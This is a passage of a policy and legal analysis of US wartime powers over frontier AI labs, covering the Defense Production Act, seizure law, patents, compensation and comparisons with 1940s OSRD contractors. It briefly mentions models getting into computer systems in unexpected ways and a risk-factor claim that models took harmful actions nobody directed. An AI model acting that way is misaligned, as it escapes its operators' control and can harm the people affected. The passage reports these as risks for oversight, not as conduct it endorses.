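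On September 29 Trump signed an accord with Amodei, Elon Musk and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, an Associated Press report on WSVN, sets out the main terms. Each company would put "robust internal controls" in place, work with an independent outside auditor to check them, and have a committee of its board review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary. Its text leaves open whether these steps could later become law, and the companies were already taking some of them or had promised to.

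CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* cites a White House statement on the dates that officials and the companies set at a meeting on December 3. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will introduce controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. Because each company hires its own auditor, the usefulness of the audits will depend largely on what the auditors are allowed to see and whom they tell. In the synthetic penicillin program, by contrast, the OSRD could inspect the contractors' work and records itself.

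Two senators want to make some reporting compulsory for companies that sell AI to the Pentagon. Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on the day of the accord. According to The Vanguard USA, the bill would cover companies that hold or seek at least $100 million in defense AI contracts and have either spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or used a model from a company that has.

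These suppliers would have to report how they vet staff and protect model weights from theft, and disclose break-ins, sabotage and other serious security incidents. They would have 72 hours to tell the Pentagon about anything that posed an acute risk to national security. The bill would make this reporting a condition of selling to the government, much as the OSRD made reporting inventions a condition of its research funding. In mid-October the bill was before the Senate Armed Services Committee, and neither chamber had passed it.

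## What could the government compel an AI lab to do in wartime?

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, it lost contracts and customers, but nobody ordered it to work for the military. In wartime, the government could go further under existing laws. It could make a lab fill government orders before other customers' orders, reserve part of a data center, demand safety test results, bar foreigners from accessing a model and, in narrower circumstances, take over a facility. Congress wrote most of these laws with factories in mind, and courts have hardly considered how they apply to a company whose main product is an AI model. Lawyers can therefore only predict how courts would rule on many points.

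### Is the Defense Production Act in force?

The Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed early in the Korean War, is the broadest of these laws. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, stresses that the act's powers go beyond military equipment and "commandeering", and that its application to AI "can be substantial".

Most of the act is temporary, and those parts lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. The latest extension, which the U.S. Congress passed on September 1, 2026, keeps them in force until December 11 instead of September 30. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the extension became law the next day. Government funding and several other laws also expire on December 11. The law firm Holland & Knight, writing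 in Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), thought Congress might combine extensions in a large year-end package or put off the hard decisions until 2027.

If the Defense Production Act lapsed, agencies could not sign new contracts with priority ratings or add ratings to old ones. They could arguably still place priority orders under certain contracts that already carried a rating, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists a few sections that do not expire. These include section 708, which covers voluntary agreements, but not the powers to make companies prioritize rated orders or provide information.

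A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) notes that a committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but the Senate had no companion bill by mid-August. The bill would let the president use the act's priority powers only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A president could easily declare an emergency in a war over Taiwan, so this limit would matter more in a peacetime dispute such as the one with Anthropic.

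### Military orders first

Title I of the Defense Production Act contains its main powers of compulsion. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, divides them into two groups. The less controversial is the power to have government orders filled before those of other customers, which the government regularly uses for defense purchases, including software.

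Under the Commerce Department's regulations for the Defense Production Act, an agency puts a rating on its order. If the company cannot fill every order on time, it must fill the rated one first, and it must pass the rating on to its own suppliers. If a lab could run 1,000 copies of its best model at once and the military needed 300, the lab would have to provide them and divide the other 700 among its other customers. If it rented its computers from a cloud company, it would have to pass the rating on to that company. A large enough order could also delay the lab's next model, because labs need many of the same chips for training. The act protects a company that complies from having to pay damages to customers whose orders it fails to fill on time as a result.

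Under the second group, the president can require a company to accept a contract and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he considers appropriate. Data centers clearly count as facilities. The Commerce Department's regulations describe three kinds of allocation order, which can require a company to reserve capacity for future defense orders, to take or avoid a particular action, or to keep a given use below a set maximum. The government could presumably use them to reserve a share of a lab's compute for the military, to make a cloud company host another lab's defense work, or to limit the chips available for consumer products.

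Rozenshtein points out that the government rationed aluminum and copper in this way during the Korean War and redirected medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. But James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, has found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since Korea, so few courts have had to interpret it.

The Congressional Research Service explains that the president must first find that a material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government could not otherwise get enough without seriously disrupting civilian supply. The statute requires these findings for controlling a material's general distribution in the market, so the president would need them to ration AI chips nationwide, but perhaps not to give one lab a military order.

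### New terms and retrained models

Lawyers disagree more about whether the government could make a lab supply its model without limits on use, or train a different one. The question arose in February 2026, when Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the DPA. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the threat by the end of the week. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), writing for the law firm Jones Walker, describe the threat as an attempt to make a company redesign its product's safety features. Rozenshtein thinks the Pentagon more likely wanted the existing model under a contract without Anthropic's restrictions.

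The government could reasonably argue that the narrower demand is an order for an existing product on new terms, since the model's weights and abilities would stay the same and the allocation power expressly covers conditions. Anthropic could reply that its limits are part of the service it sells and that it offers no one an unrestricted version. Charlie Bullock, another lawyer, considers neither argument "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power somewhat favors the government.

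Under the regulations, an AI company can normally reject a rated order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer that will not accept its regular terms of sale. But the Commerce Department can direct it to accept such an order, so these protections depend on the administration making the demand.

Forcing a lab to retrain its model would be harder to justify, because the result looks much more like a new product. Some federal agencies have claimed that they can order products a company does not normally make, but Baker thinks Congress would have had to grant that power clearly. The Supreme Court's recent decision against President Trump's emergency tariffs suggests that judges will hesitate to read broad powers into vague laws. However, the act defines "services" to include the development of critical technology, which might cover retraining.

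Rozenshtein compares this with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A federal magistrate judge in New York refused one request because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI was relying on an old law that only fills gaps in courts' powers. The government would start from a stronger position against a lab because the Defense Production Act lets the president compel production.

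The two demands may be difficult to separate. A government that got the contract terms it wanted might soon need the lab to retrain the model as well, because changing the contract doesn't remove refusals the model was trained to make.

A lab that disobeyed a valid order could face criminal penalties. Bullock therefore expects a company to comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order, which a judge can sometimes do within days. The government might not have to issue an order, because a credible threat of one can be enough to persuade a company.

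### Loans and reports

Title III of the DPA lets the government pay for things rather than demand them. It can make or guarantee loans, buy goods, promise future purchases and subsidize production. A lab could receive a loan for a data center or a government commitment to buy computing time for several years. Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) summarizes a recent use of Title III to expand petroleum production and refining capacity.

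Spending under the Defense Production Act (DPA) has usually been modest by the standards of AI companies. According to the Congressional Research Service, the DPA fund can carry over only $750 million in uncommitted money each year, and spending more than $50 million on purchases or subsidies to fix a single shortfall normally requires an act of Congress. However, the president can waive some requirements, as he did for petroleum. The Pentagon has also requested about $30.4 billion for DPA programs in fiscal 2027, nearly $19 billion of which would go to chemicals, strategic materials, missiles and munitions.

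The government has used the Defense Production Act on AI labs mainly to get information. Title VII of the act lets it require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies building especially large models to report on their training, cybersecurity and safety test results (Bloomberg Law, *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight*, 2023). The companies also had to report who held the model weights and how they were protecting them, but they did not have to hand the weights over.

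The first reports were due in January 2024. That September the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made regular reporting permanent, but it never finalized the rule. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, after Republicans had attacked the reporting requirement as overreach. The revocation ended the requirement but not the president's power under the DPA to impose it, so a wartime president could demand such reports again as long as the act was in force.

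### Agreements between competitors

Section 708 addresses the antitrust concern Merck raised in the 1941 penicillin talks. It lets competitors make a "voluntary agreement" for national defense at the government's initiative and cite it as a defense against antitrust claims.

An article on Mondaq, a legal news site, describes how the government makes agreements that give companies antitrust protection. The government consults companies and usually holds its meetings in public, unless defense or confidentiality requires otherwise. The attorney general, after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, must decide that the agreement is necessary for national defense and that nothing less restrictive would do. The government normally publishes the agreement, and the attorney general reports on it to Congress and the president every year. The protection covers only what companies do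 under the terms of the agreement and excludes deliberate antitrust violations. No court has published a decision on the limits of this protection.

The second Trump administration has used section 708 twice. One agreement lets nuclear fuel companies plan together to expand every stage of production, from mining to recycling. In the other case, Trump authorized the secretary of war on June 11, 2026, to arrange agreements among munitions makers so they could share supply chain information and respond to shortages together. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* quotes Pentagon official Michael Cadenazzi as saying the department sometimes needed "the collective wisdom of all the assembled companies".

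Neither use concerned AI, and no AI agreement under section 708 appears to exist. In a war, such an agreement could let OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about attacks on their systems, divide up defense research, or lend one another compute. It could not force an unwilling lab to take part. A company that joined would have to trust its rivals with information, which most of the penicillin firms were unwilling to do.

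### Taking over a facility

The DPA originally let the government requisition property too, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The current law most similar to the 1940 seizure power is section 18 of the selective service law, which Congress passed in 1948 and which is still in force although nobody is being drafted. It lets the president order articles or materials from any company with a plant, mine or other facility able to produce them, provided Congress has authorized the government to buy them exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program. If the company does not fill the order ahead of its other work, the government can take over the facility on much the same terms as in 1940, with the same penalties for anyone who willfully refuses.

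A lab could argue that a model is not an "article" or "material", or that the government does not buy a product exclusively for the military when millions of civilians use it. A version trained for the Pentagon would fit the wording better, and a data center could well count as an "other facility". No court seems to have decided any of this. The government can use section 18 only if a company has failed to fill an order, so it would have no grounds under that section to seize a lab that complied under protest.

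A separate law, with roots in 1916, gives the president similar powers over manufacturers when the country is at war or war is imminent. The DPA lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991. During that lapse, President George H. W. Bush delegated these powers to federal agencies in January 1991, just before the Gulf War. A government at war could do the same if Congress missed the December deadline, but it would lose the DPA's broader power to allocate services.

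### Foreign users and patents

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 covers threats that come largely from abroad. After declaring a national emergency, the president can block transactions involving property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. For example, he could forbid a lab from serving customers in China or taking money from certain foreign investors. If a foreign country attacked the United States, he could also confiscate that country's property here. The act does not let him order an American lab to work for the military. Export controls can also cut off a lab's foreign users, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026.

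The Patent Office can still impose secrecy on inventions, now under a 1951 law. An order normally lasts a year and the government can renew it, but in a declared war it continues until a year after the fighting ends. Inventors have more protection than in the 1940s, because they can appeal and can seek compensation before the patent is granted. These orders apply to patent applications, so they generally wouldn't cover model weights and the many training methods that labs keep secret instead of patenting.

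The 1918 patent rule is also still in force. When the government or its suppliers use a patented invention, the owner can claim payment but cannot stop them. If OpenAI held a patent on a training method, the Pentagon could have Google use the method for a military model. But OpenAI would not have to explain how to make it work or hand over its model weights.

### Compensation, the steel mills and free speech

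The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. This applies even to short seizures in wartime. In 1951 the Supreme Court held that the government's seizure of a coal mine during a 1943 strike was a taking, even though the company's own managers continued to run the mine. In 1984 the Court ruled that trade secrets can also be property, so a lab would have a good claim if the government copied its weights. The amount of compensation would be hard to set because the lab would still have its own copy, but that copy might be worth much less if the government gave another to a competitor.

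The duty to pay compensation does little to prevent a seizure, because courts will not normally stop a taking that Congress has authorized if the owner can sue for payment later. Compensation also does not reach everyone a seizure harms. During the First World War the government took a steel company's entire output for a year, and a customer with a valuable contract for some of that steel sued. In 1923 the Supreme Court held that the government owed the customer nothing. Businesses that depend on a lab's model could also go uncompensated if the government seized it.

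The steel case of 1952 is the main limit on a president who acts alone. On April 8, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Truman argued that the army needed the steel, and he relied on his general powers as president and commander in chief rather than on a statute. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6 to 3 on June 2. Congress had already passed laws that allowed seizure under certain conditions, including section 18, but the government admitted it had not met those conditions. Congress had also considered and rejected a broader seizure power for labor disputes in 1947.

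A president who seized a lab would therefore need a law that covered the seizure, so the doubts about section 18 would matter. But the ruling does not prevent Congress from passing a new law, and Congress can act quickly in wartime. It passed the First War Powers Act within two weeks of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Free speech is the least settled of these limits. If deciding how to train a model is like an editor deciding what to publish, an order to remove the model's refusals might force the company to express values it rejects. Rozenshtein notes that in 2024 the Supreme Court treated some of social media companies' choices about what to show users as protected speech, but several justices doubted how far this should go. The free speech argument looks stronger against an order to retrain than against a priority order, which leaves the model as it is. The appeals court rejected Anthropic's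 free speech claim in September because the company had refused a contract term. That reasoning would be hard to apply to an order to retrain, since the company would have no choice about the contract.

### The people who do the work

These powers all apply to companies, property or information, and none lets the government order a particular researcher to invent something. An engineer who objected to a DPA order could resign. The president has had no authority to draft anyone since 1973, and Congress would have to restore it. Even then, the constitutional ban on involuntary servitude would make it much harder to assign civilians to a private company than to draft them into the armed forces.

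*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, a former employee of a frontier lab, leaves the law aside and assumes that a determined government will find a way to get its order obeyed. In its imagined scenario, a lab retrains its model as ordered but takes twice as long as usual, because people stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves. Three or four important researchers then leave within a month, beginning with those who worked on the model's safety. Within a year, the model may be behind its competitors. This is a thought experiment by someone who sympathizes with the lab's staff, and a war might make many of them more willing to help. The central point is still sound, because much of what keeps a lab ahead is knowledge that its staff have never written down, which the government cannot seize along with the computers.

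The government does have indirect means of pressure. Many researchers at the labs depend on visas, and officials could speed up renewals for companies that cooperate and delay them for others. Staff may also lose bargaining power as labs automate more of their research. jhallard writes that the last fifty people at a lab may remain impossible to replace, or the number of irreplaceable staff may keep falling faster than anyone expects, and that nobody inside the labs knows which will happen.

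## How do AI labs differ from the contractors of 1940?

Laws written for steel mills and aircraft plants do not fit AI labs well, and the OSRD's contracts might not either. Bush dealt mostly with universities that had scientists but little money, and with manufacturers that wanted to protect their peacetime business. A frontier lab has its own money, customers all over the world and a product that already works. A few of these differences would make a wartime contract easier to arrange, while others would make it harder or only more expensive.

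### Money

Gross and Sampat estimate that the OSRD spent 10 to 100 times as much as the whole federal government had invested in research before the war. MIT's contracts for the Radiation Laboratory alone came to more than three times what all American universities had spent on research in a prewar year. A university president who turned Bush down could not have found money on that scale anywhere else.

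AI companies can. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before it listed its shares. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, its revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. It had an operating loss of $693 million in those six months, so its operating costs were about $17 billion. The OSRD's spending over the whole war was worth just over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. Even after allowing for inflation since 2022, one lab now spends more in half a year than the OSRD did in its entire existence. (Anthropic also reported a pre-tax loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but most of that was an accounting charge, caused by the rising value of notes that convert into shares.)

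The Pentagon's 2025 award to Anthropic, worth up to $200 million over two years, would have covered about two days of the company's costs at the rate of early 2026. A government at war could offer far more. The $30.4 billion that the Pentagon requested for Defense Production Act programs in fiscal 2027 would cover about 11 months. The government can still afford a lab's services, but other buyers now can too.

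The OSRD's payment formula would also need to change. It gave a firm its direct costs plus 100 percent of the salaries on the project. If a lab spent $10 million on salaries and $90 million on rented computers, it would receive $110 million. That would pay for the project but contribute nothing toward the cost of training the model the lab brought to it. The radio companies had a similar complaint about the know-how they had developed at their own expense, which the long-form patent clause partly addressed. A lab would probably want a commercial price instead, which would make the contract more expensive but no harder to write.

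### Customers

An AI lab working for the government would also have civilian customers. Universities gave up teaching time and their own research to work for the OSRD, but they had no product to withdraw from sale. Radar manufacturers did have other customers, but by the middle of the war these were mostly other branches of the military.

OpenAI had about 800 million monthly users at the end of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. Anthropic sells more to businesses. In the 12 months to September 30, 2026, more than 11,900 customers, including over half of the Fortune 500, each brought it at least $100,000. Its five biggest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue, but none provided more than 10 percent.

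A lab can serve the military and its other customers together as long as it has enough computers. If it runs short, some customers have to wait, possibly including companies that supply the armed forces. jhallard, the former lab employee, describes a cycle in which the best model attracts the most users, whose requests and feedback help the lab train a better one. If the Pentagon took all of a lab's capacity for a year, the lab would lose that feedback as well as sales, and might become a worse supplier.

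Commercial demand is also partly useful to the government. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, divides the labs' possible markets into businesses, consumers, governments and the labs' own internal use. It predicts that businesses and governments will be the more cautious buyers and so will reward safe and secure products. A lab that has made its model dependable for a bank has done some of the work the military would want. Commercial customers therefore make a government contract harder only when it would take computing power away from them, which a large war might require.

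### Owners and creditors

MIT, Harvard and Caltech were run by trustees who did not expect a financial return. But the OSRD also worked with privately owned companies, such as Western Electric, which belonged to AT&T, and DuPont, which belonged to its shareholders. AI labs differ from these companies in how they raise money and who has voting control.

Anthropic has five classes of shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year*. Public investors have one vote per share, and strategic partners mostly have none. The seven founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes, while an independent body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that any four founders can decide how the joint share votes on ordinary matters.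 Bush settled the membership of the NDRC in a few telephone calls, and an official negotiating with Anthropic would also need to persuade only a few people. But if they refused, the other shareholders could hardly outvote them.

Other labs have different owners. Google's lab is part of a large public company. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's backers included Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as two foreign backers, SoftBank of Japan and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. The government would want to keep military information from foreign investors, which makes a contract slightly harder to draft.

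The labs also have enormous bills. Mint puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion, roughly 100 times what the OSRD spent. About half is due by the end of 2030. Anthropic's suppliers include Alphabet and SpaceX, which both own competing labs. When Congress was late with the Radiation Laboratory's money in 1941, one rich man could guarantee half a million dollars in salaries, but only a government could offer a comparable guarantee to a frontier lab.

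The historian Adam Tooze thinks the wartime comparison fails mainly because of differences in political economy. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) writes that "political economy" separates the present from the Manhattan Project, and that "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" now drive the dangerous technologies. He repeats a colleague's observation that winding down the bomb project would not have crashed the stock market. Relatedly, CNAS worries that the government could lose power over an AI company that had become too big to fail.

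jhallard goes further and imagines a dispute with the government frightening investors so badly that a lab can no longer meet its commitments and needs a rescue. Events since then count against the strongest version of this. Anthropic lost its Pentagon contracts in March 2026, yet its operating losses shrank and it raised $81.3 billion from investors in November. However, the Pentagon's measures, which also restricted military contractors' use of Claude, left Anthropic in control of its computers. Investors might react differently if the government took half of them.

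These debts may even make a lab more willing to take government contracts, because a company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computers has good reason to want a customer that will pay for years. Tooze's argument applies better to a government that wants to stop or interrupt a lab's business than to one that wants to buy from it.

### Where the experts are

More than three quarters of the country's top physicists had taken part in OSRD research before Pearl Harbor, and scientists also ran the agency. Gross and Sampat note that many of its leaders had never managed applied research but were experts in their fields. They could tell a promising proposal from a weak one and, six months later, judge whether the work deserved more money.

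Most of the comparable experts on frontier models work for the companies that make them. jhallard thinks that only three or four organizations can produce the best models, and that a handful of researchers can determine whether a lab is one of them. CNAS points out that companies are leading the development of AI while people are still discovering what it can do. It wants the government to require labs to disclose certain severe risks, particularly from models they use internally, because outsiders are unlikely to notice those risks.

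An opinion article in Mint calls AI and the bomb project "polar opposites" for this reason. It argues that the government began the atomic work, oversaw all of it and understood the science exactly. The article exaggerates how much anyone understood, since at the end of 1942 nobody knew which process would produce the explosive. AI labs do not fully understand their own work either. According to jhallard, researchers often get excellent results they cannot explain. Bush had an advantage because the people best able to judge the uncertainties worked for him.

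Without such people, officials could sign a contract with a lab but would find it hard to supervise. A lab might, for instance, supply a weaker model than the one its own staff used, and the Pentagon might not notice. The government could recruit from the labs, as Bush recruited from MIT and Bell Laboratories, but the conflicts of interest would be much larger. Each of Anthropic's founders owns more than 200 million shares, worth about $15 billion at the $74 price assumed in the prospectus. Compton's ties to MIT created a milder conflict, since he had no shares in it.

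Universities could provide more independent judges. Gross and Sampat count nearly 300 active American research universities today, compared with dozens capable of doing OSRD work in the 1940s. If the labs gave them enough access, university computer scientists could review the labs' work, as outside physicists reviewed the uranium program for the NDRC.

### Staff

Anthropic had revenue of $6.6 million per employee in the 12 months to September 2026, which implies an average staff of just over 5,000. That is somewhat more than the Radiation Laboratory had at its peak, but the two staffs are in very different positions.

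An AI researcher who leaves a lab can usually join a competitor, because California does not enforce noncompete agreements, whereas a young physicist who left the Radiation Laboratory risked the draft. jhallard writes that a researcher in the top 1 percent may earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th percentile, and that a surprising share of the core researchers already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Higher pay would not easily persuade such people to do military work they disliked. Some have also put their principles ahead of money before. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over disagreements about safety when leaving looked like a poor financial decision.

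AI researchers might still agree to help in a war. Anthropic was supplying the Pentagon when it objected to two uses of its model, and an attack on American forces could change many minds. But a contract with an AI company does not require its researchers to stay, so their consent would matter more than it did in 1943.

Staffing is the clearest case in which contracting has become harder, and nationality is another complication. It was already one during the war, when Szilard, from Hungary, and Fermi, from Italy, worked on the Manhattan Project. Many researchers at AI labs depend on visas. jhallard expects that classified work would divide a lab into people with and without security clearance, and make it harder for them to talk to one another. If the government restricted a military model as strictly as it restricted two of Anthropic's commercial models in June 2026, some of the people who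 built it might be unable to use it.

The government could try to assemble its own team, as the NDRC did at MIT. Meta tried something similar by hiring researchers from OpenAI and Google's DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars. In early 2026, jhallard thought Meta had still not caught up. By June, *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (Ferguson, 2026) listed it among the five American companies leading the field. It is therefore too early to say that the method fails, but it was expensive and not quick.

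Unlike the wartime contractors, labs also have AI models that do some of their work. Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Writing code is only part of research, but a government with a copy of the model would have some of what the lab's engineers use to do their jobs.

### A product that can be copied

Radar was hard to mass-produce even after the laboratory had a working set. Gross and Sampat quote a historian's list of what manufacturers needed: trained engineers, detailed specifications, test equipment, small orders to learn on, help with special tools, and sometimes new methods of packing. Hundreds of subcontractors made the parts. An engineer or a production line could work on only one job at a time.

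A lab can copy a finished model onto a military network and keep selling it to everyone else. The military needs chips to run its copy, but no one has to build a second model. This is the strongest reason to expect contracting to be easier than it was in 1940. However, jhallard expects a model to fall behind the best commercial ones within about three months, so the Pentagon would need a contract that includes continual updates.

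Copying also makes secrets harder to keep. Anthropic estimates that customers breaking its terms of service provided 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue. According to Mint, these customers probably include other AI labs training their own models on Claude's answers. Wartime enemies could learn about radar by capturing a set, but they couldn't study one through an ordinary customer account, as rivals can with an AI model.

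If the government wanted exclusive use of a model, the lab would have to keep it off the market and would expect payment for the lost sales. Even without exclusive use, officials might want a say in what the lab released to the public. The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) raises this problem in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an article on nuclear analogies. She compares the American president, who has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, with a lab's chief executive, who can decide to release a model that other people later use to harm millions. She finds the comparison useful as a warning about leaving such decisions to one person, but the harm from a model comes later, through its users. The OSRD did not have to address public release in its research contracts, because its contractors were not selling secret radar sets to the public.

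### Technology that already exists

According to CNAS, the usual path of nuclear technology ran from European academics to a government program and then, after a 1954 law, to private power companies. In AI, the companies came first. The Pentagon can try a model before paying for it, whereas the NDRC had to pay for research on radar sets that did not yet exist.

AI labs differ less from the OSRD's contractors than they appear to, because some wartime programs also adapted existing technology. The magnetron and purified penicillin both predated the OSRD's work on them, and its programs turned them into something an army could use. Adapting a commercial AI model to plan supply routes or find faults in aircraft would be similar work, and an OSRD-style contract would suit it well.

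A first contract is much easier to arrange when the product already exists, because the government can make an ordinary purchase. But Bush agreed on the problem with his contractors before they began work. By the time the government buys an AI model, the lab has already chosen how to train it, which requests it should refuse and what terms customers must accept. Those choices are harder to change later than to settle at the start. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon started over choices of this kind.

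### What has stayed the same

Frontier AI is at least as concentrated as wartime radar. Three universities received nearly half of the OSRD's research money, and observers today name between three and five leading American labs. But the OSRD chose to concentrate its work and had hundreds of other contractors, while a government that wants the best models today has only a few companies to ask. It can make them compete with one another, as the Pentagon did when it signed up Anthropic's rivals, but each refusal removes a large part of the supply.

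The research is uncertain in both cases. jhallard writes that a lab's success depends to a depressing degree on luck, including the settings it happens to choose for a training run, and argues that the government could not specify in advance what a retrained model should be like. The NDRC had the same difficulty with radar and solved it by agreeing in its contracts to pay for an honest attempt and a report. Those terms could be useful again, because promising an exact result would be risky for a lab.

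The two situations are also alike in their urgency. In 1942 Bush and Conant feared that Germany might be ahead of them in atomic research. At the beginning of 2026, jhallard estimated that American labs led their Chinese competitors by about seven months. If the lead is that short, the government would have reason to let work start under a letter of intent, as the OSRD did, and negotiate the details later.

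### MIT, Western Electric or DuPont?

The companies that worked for the wartime government may be better models for AI labs than the Radiation Laboratory, which people tend to think of when they compare AI labs with the OSRD's contractors.

| | MIT | Western Electric | DuPont at Hanford | A frontier AI lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime business | Teaching and research | Telephone equipment | Chemicals | AI models |
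| Owner | None (trustees governed it) | AT&T | Shareholders | Founders and investors, or a parent company |
| Main contribution to the work | A home for scientists from many institutions | Its own know-how and factories | Engineering, based on other people's science | An existing model and the people who improve it |

Among the OSRD's contractors, MIT had the staff most like an AI lab's, with thousands of able people in one place working on problems that nobody could fully specify. In most other ways, an AI lab is closer to Western Electric, the OSRD's largest company contractor. Western Electric had an established business to protect, could gain from production orders, and could return to its old customers after the war. An AI lab would bargain for much the same things.

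DuPont had only $5.4 million in OSRD contracts, and its most important war work was for the Army. At Hanford, others supplied the science and the government owned the plant, so DuPont is a poor match for a lab that trains its own models. But DuPont also demanded protection from lawsuits, and a lab asked to put its models into weapons systems could reasonably want the government to cover any damage they cause. The first of the 88 risks listed in Anthropic's prospectus is that its models have behaved in unintended ways and may take harmful actions that nobody directed.

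Judged on money alone, the makers of natural penicillin resemble AI labs more than any of these three do. They paid for their own research, expected to profit from sales and were reluctant to show their methods to competitors.

### Critics of the Manhattan Project analogy

American officials have preferred the Manhattan Project to any of these examples as a model for AI. Gibbons cites a 2024 report to Congress by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the race for AI "Manhattan Project 2".

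Some of the criticism concerns the bomb project's single goal. Responding to the Genesis Mission in *America's Genesis Mission*, Li (2025), who directs a technology institute at a Chinese research organization, argues that concentrating resources on one breakthrough suited the 1940s but does not suit AI. Gross and Sampat report a similar objection to using the bomb project as a model for climate research, because it had one technological aim and one government customer. They mostly agree, but add that the OSRD as a whole had dozens of aims and several military customers. Military AI also has many uses, from intelligence analysis to cyber defense, so Li's objection applies much less to the OSRD.

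Gross and Sampat also note that the OSRD worked for the armed forces, whereas private companies and households have to buy and use the results of climate research. This difference limits the comparison with AI labs too, because they depend on private buyers. No wartime contract offers guidance on managing a technology that half of the largest American companies already use.

Defenders of the comparison usually point to the stakes. The Spectator Australia (2025) considers it "not a foolish way of thinking", since the winner of the AI race may shape the world that everyone else lives in. That gives the government a reason to care about AI, but little guidance on how to deal with the companies. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) is more specific and identifies talent and steady research funding as the Manhattan Project's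 real lessons. The wartime radar program supports those lessons just as well as the bomb project does. Ferguson looks to the Cold War instead and wants a strategic doctrine and arms control for AI, which are matters between governments.

Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop coronavirus vaccines in 2020, offers better support for the wartime model. It took the Manhattan Project as its explicit inspiration, and it worked. According to Gross and Sampat, the government backed several vaccines at once and paid for production capacity before anyone knew which would succeed. Some of the manufacturers were established companies with other products, other customers and shareholders, so a company can have all of these and still take a crisis contract. But a vaccine is a defined product, and the government was not asking the companies to put it to a use they had ruled out.

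Tooze complains more broadly that people turn to history when they are uncertain and choose stories that end well. He says they talk more about the Manhattan Project than about Hiroshima. Accounts of the OSRD deserve the same suspicion, because it was on the winning side and its own staff wrote much of its history. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who uses the 1940s to predict how an AI race will end, but a weaker objection to borrowing a payment rule or a performance clause, which a lawyer can test against the facts of a particular lab.

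## Who would own a model built under a wartime contract?

A government could copy the OSRD's two patent clauses into a contract with a frontier lab, but they dealt with inventions and would cover little of what the lab had to offer. A company can patent a new machine or method if it publishes how it works, but a trained model is a file of numbers, which does not normally qualify for a patent. Patents on methods have not kept rivals out either. Google holds a patent on the transformer, the basic design of most large language models, and its competitors have built their businesses on it.

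Labs protect their work mainly by keeping it secret. A competitor with a copy of the weights could run the model without repeating the training. The training methods and data are also valuable, though a lab may have licensed some of the data on terms that forbid sharing it. The law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable care to keep it secret. Copyright may not help much, because American copyright requires a human author and a computer calculates the weights.

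Licensing model weights is riskier for the owner than licensing a patent. A published patent already discloses how the invention works, so the licensee needs only permission to use it. A lab that licensed its weights would have to hand them over or keep them on machines it controlled.

### Today's default rules

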